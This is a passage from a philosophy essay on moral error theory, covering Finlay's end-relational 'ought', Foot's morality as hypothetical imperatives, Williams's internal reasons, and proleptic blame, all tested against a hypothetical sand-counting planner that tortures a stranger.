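The philosopher Stephen Finlay used to be an error theorist. He still accepts the second premise, but in *The error in the error theory* (2008) he rejects the first. On his account, a moral "ought" has an unstated end:

*Relative to end E, S ought to do x.*

If E is general human wellbeing, the planner ought to stop, because torture is bad for the stranger whatever the planner wants. But the planner has a reason to stop only if it cares about human wellbeing. This account also fits the habit of condemnation that Joyce describes. Someone who condemns a murderer measures his act against an end she cares about, so she doesn't need to find out whether he cares about it too.

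People leave the end unstated because they usually share it. A rugby captain who tells his team which play to run doesn't begin with "in order to win this game". Finlay thinks that when we leave the end unstated with someone who does not share it, we are demanding that he adopt it. This would explain why moral language sounds authoritative even if nothing has the authority Mackie described.

Joyce objects that nobody would accept a judge at the Nuremberg trials who prefaced his condemnation with "According to our standards". Finlay agrees that the judge would have said scandalously little, because the added words remove the demand, but denies that the judge would be talking about his own standards. If the unstated end is human wellbeing, the judge is saying that the Nazis' acts were disastrous for human beings. That is true whatever standards he or the Nazis hold, so he can tell them that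 what they did was wrong regardless of anyone's moral standards.

Finlay thinks that people's moral claims can be true even if most people do believe that morality has authority over everyone. He imagines an ancient sailor who sees an anchored ship stay where it is while another drifts away. The sailor may believe in absolute rest, which doesn't exist, but he is still right about which ship moved, because he is responding to the ships' positions relative to their surroundings. By contrast, "she is a witch" is always false, because nobody who understands the word would go on calling a woman a witch after learning that she has no supernatural powers.

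"Wrong" is like "witch" if we would stop calling an act wrong on learning that the agent had no reason to act otherwise. Finlay thinks we wouldn't stop, because we can imagine a rational villain and can understand someone who asks whether it is rational to do what morality requires. Mackie and Joyce think that a competent speaker who became convinced that a murderer had no reason to refrain could not coherently call the murder wrong.

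Both sides have some evidence. Some of Harman's students stopped calling his Martians' attacks wrong when he reminded them that the Martians had no reason to refrain, while Railton and many others see nothing incoherent in a knave who knows that he is unjust. Speakers probably differ, which helps Finlay more than Joyce, because Joyce needs the presupposition to be essential to moral thought, while Finlay can allow that some people make it. Kalf, who defends an error theory in his doctoral thesis, also finds the usual argument that moral claims conceptually entail this authority highly problematic.

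Finlay adds that we seldom argue with anyone we believe to have completely different basic concerns. Opponents of abortion try to show that a fetus is an innocent person because they assume their listeners already think it wrong to kill innocent people. Most moral talk is between people who share many basic concerns, so a theory of what "wrong" means should not start with the planner.

Finlay's account is less helpful to someone who wants a single standard for every speaker. If one person's unstated end is human wellbeing and another's is the honour of the tribe, they may not contradict each other when one calls an act wrong and the other denies it. Finlay acknowledges this worry and addresses it elsewhere. The community theorist can accept what he says about authority and still avoid the worry by holding that "wrong" refers to the same judges whoever is speaking.

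### Foot's volunteers

Before Mackie's book appeared, Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) challenged the idea of moral authority by comparing morality with etiquette. Rules of etiquette, like club rules, apply even to people who do not care about them. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not withdraw the instruction after learning that the member is resigning tomorrow.

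Kant's followers, who think morality is different, might say that someone who ignores it is inconsistent. Foot replies that he is inconsistent only if he has accepted its rules. It is also consistent to want other people not to do to you what you plan to do to them. The planner can consistently object to being tortured, because this would interrupt the counting, and still torture others to speed the counting up. Foot thinks an irrational act is one that defeats the agent's own purposes. She concludes that a man who rejects morality can be convicted of "villainy but not of inconsistency".

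People also say that we "have to" be moral, or that morality is inescapable. Foot looks for a sense in which this is true. A man has to go along if stronger men drag him, an invalid has to stay in bed or get worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted the job, but people mean none of these things when they talk about morality. Foot suggests that they may be reporting a feeling produced by strict moral teaching. They can feel bound to be moral without there being any special bond, just as someone can feel as if he is falling without moving downwards.

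Foot thinks morality is still less trivial than table manners because of what people care about. A charitable person wants other people to be well, and can want this for its own sake without first believing that reason requires it. People will sacrifice a great deal for justice or liberty, while hardly anyone could be devoted to answering letters correctly. Some people fear that morality will collapse if it depends on what people happen to care about. Foot answers with the siege of Leningrad, where only the citizens' loyalty to their city kept the Germans out, and they were not troubled that this loyalty was contingent. She suggests that we think of ourselves as volunteers in the fight against inhumanity.

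The example shows that people can rely on one another without supposing that reason compels them. It is less reassuring about the planner, which never volunteered and has no comrades. Foot can say that the planner morally ought to care about the stranger, but she denies that this gives it a reason to start caring.

Foot later retracted her view, as Finlay notes, but Kant's followers still need to answer her challenge. Korsgaard's attempt relies on the disputed claim that a reason for the victim must also be a reason for the torturer.

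### Williams on reasons

Foot's argument leaves open what gives anyone a reason to do anything. Bernard Williams offers a general answer in *Internal and external reasons*. In the form that Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, quotes from a later essay, it comes to this:

*A has a reason to do x only if A could reach the decision to do x by sound deliberation from the motives A already has.*

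Williams counts loyalties, emotional dispositions and long-term projects as motives, along with ordinary desires, and he doesn't assume that people are selfish. Sound deliberation corrects false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. Deliberation also includes imagining a plan more fully, weighing conflicting aims, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. A person can therefore have reasons that she hasn't noticed, and Williams thinks it is often unclear what conclusions she could reach by deliberating.

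He contrasts these internal reasons with external ones, which would apply to someone whatever her motives. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams argues against external reasons roughly as follows:

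1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason.
2. Since he has no motive to enlist now, he would first have to come to believe that his family's tradition is a reason, and so acquire a new motive.
3. He would have to acquire it by deliberating correctly. A stirring speech that simply changed him would not show that he had the reason all along.
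4. But if he could reach the new motive by deliberating from his present ones, the reason would be internal.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else. His critics reject the third step. McDowell replies that a person may come to see a reason correctly through something more like a conversion than an argument. A robust realist can likewise say that the stranger's agony is a reason for the planner to stop, even though the planner couldn't reach that conclusion by reasoning from its present aims. Williams doesn't prove these critics wrong, but he leaves them needing to explain what they are adding when they say that Owen or the planner has a reason.

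His formula alone does not settle the planner's case either. Bagley points out that Korsgaard, Smith and Julia Markovits have argued that sound deliberation would lead everyone to morality. If they were right, the planner would have an internal reason to stop. Otherwise, deliberating from its concern with sand would lead it to no other concern, and it would have no such reason.

Williams would still let us criticise someone who has no reason to do what we want. We can call him cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, or say that things would be better if he cared. But if we call him irrational while admitting that nothing he cares about supports our demand, Williams thinks we are bluffing. The Wingraves' talk of what Owen has reason to do, for example, is mainly a way to put pressure on him.

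### Blaming an outsider

Williams's view that reasons depend on motives has an awkward consequence for blame. We usually blame people because we think they had a reason to act otherwise. As Ng (2022) explains in *Blame Without Reasons*, Williams's view seems to restrict blame to people whose motives already gave them such a reason, but we ordinarily blame more people than that.

Williams therefore suggested that blame can sometimes supply the reason it refers to. Suppose a man lets down a friend whose respect he wants. At the time, perhaps nothing he cared about counted against what he did. When she blames him, he learns what she expects, and because he wants her respect, he now has a reason to behave better. Williams called this kind of blame "proleptic", meaning that it presupposes a reason it may help to create. Such blame can't work on the planner, which doesn't want anyone's respect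 except as a means to counting.

Bagley thinks that blame often aims at more than this. In his example from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*, Margaret attacks her husband Henry for condemning her sister's affair when he has had one himself. She wants him to see that he has been cruel and hypocritical, rather than apologise just to keep the peace. He accuses her of blackmail, and she lets go of his hands, stops being angry and decides to leave him.

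Bagley argues that angry blame of this kind makes sense only while the other person's response is still open. If Henry would certainly agree once someone pointed out the facts, Margaret could inform him without anger. If nothing he cares about could lead him to agree, appealing to him would be pointless. Bagley responds that people's values are often unsettled, so the same person could reason his way either to remorse or to indifference. By blaming him, we push him towards remorse and warn him that we will oppose him if he refuses.

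The planner's values are settled. It wants to count sand, and it has already considered the stranger's agony and found it irrelevant, so shouting at it as Margaret shouts at Henry would be useless. Bagley's account still allows other responses to such an offender, including contempt, rejection, and protest addressed to other people. We could also threaten the planner if we found a way to interfere with its counting, but a threat would only give it a reason to avoid us, not make it see why torture is wrong.

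Finlay connects blame with character instead. We don't usually blame people who ignore good reasons to look after their own money or health, so ignoring reasons is not enough to deserve blame. He suggests that we blame someone who understands the considerations that matter to us and is unmoved by them. The planner understands them, unlike a tiger, so on this account we can blame it even if it had no reason to act otherwise. He also says that even if judgements of blame were mistaken, judgements about wrong acts might not be.

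Bagley and Finlay need not disagree about the planner, because blame can be a judgement about someone's character as well as an appeal to him, and only the judgement fits the planner. The appeal suits the onlooker better. He asked for the entertainment, and if he is an ordinary social being, he probably has loyalties and sympathies that could lead him to regret it.

### What we can do and what we can prove

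Despite these limits on blame, we can judge the torture wrong and rescue the stranger by force if we find a way. Our reasons for a rescue are the stranger's suffering and our concern about it, and they don't depend on whether the planner could accept them.

We can also bargain. If we offer to count two beaches for the planner in return for the stranger's release, it gains a reason to stop, on Williams's account as on any other. It will keep the bargain as long as doing so helps it count. This protects the stranger without teaching the planner anything about morality, and we must still decide whether it is right to reward a torturer.

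We can prove less to the planner. We can show it that informed, social judges would disapprove of its act, and we can point out any errors in its plans. But unless Korsgaard or Smith can repair their arguments, we can't show that it must care about the judges' disapproval. A robust realist can't show this either. He can tell the planner that it has a categorical reason to stop, but the planner can understand this claim perfectly and still continue.

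If the realist is right, the planner is ignoring a reason that applies to it, and our conflict with it is more than a clash between two sets of concerns. The community theorist can say that the planner acts wrongly by a standard that is the same for every speaker, but she can't say that the standard itself gives the planner a reason to act differently. People who expect morality to give everyone such a reason will regard this as a serious loss. But the reason would not have moved the planner anyway, so the stranger is no less protected without it.

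### Where the community differs from a human standard

The idealised community has almost no advantage over a fixed human standard in answering the planner. Suppose idealised human beings and informed, social judges would both disapprove of the torture. Defenders of either view can then call it wrong, but the planner can still ask them why it should care. The human standard has an advantage of its own, since we know far more about human responses than about those of other social beings.

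The two theories differ about the social alien. Suppose that after full reflection all human beings would approve of a doctor who hid a fatal diagnosis from a patient, while equally well-informed aliens, who value candour more than we do, would disapprove. If the standard is human, the doctor acted rightly and an alien who denies it is mistaken. If the standard is that of the wider community, the human beings who call the act right and the aliens who call it wrong are both mistaken, because the judges would disagree. The wider community will therefore give fewer definite verdicts than human beings would give alone.

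A theorist with a human standard can still say that it is wrong to hurt aliens, because informed human beings would disapprove. But an alien's complaint then matters only through the way human beings would respond to it, much as a court can hear a foreigner's complaint while allowing only citizens on the jury. For the community theorist, the alien's own responses also help determine what is wrong.

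This affects blame. The alien resents free-riders, gives weight to complaints and may want the respect of beings it respects, so our blame could give it a reason to change, as Williams described. If we blamed it by a human standard, we would be asking it to answer to feelings it might not share, whereas the community's standard would have it answer to judges who include beings like itself, and it could blame us on the same terms. If it objected to how we treat each other or animals, we could not dismiss the objection on the ground that no informed human would share it.
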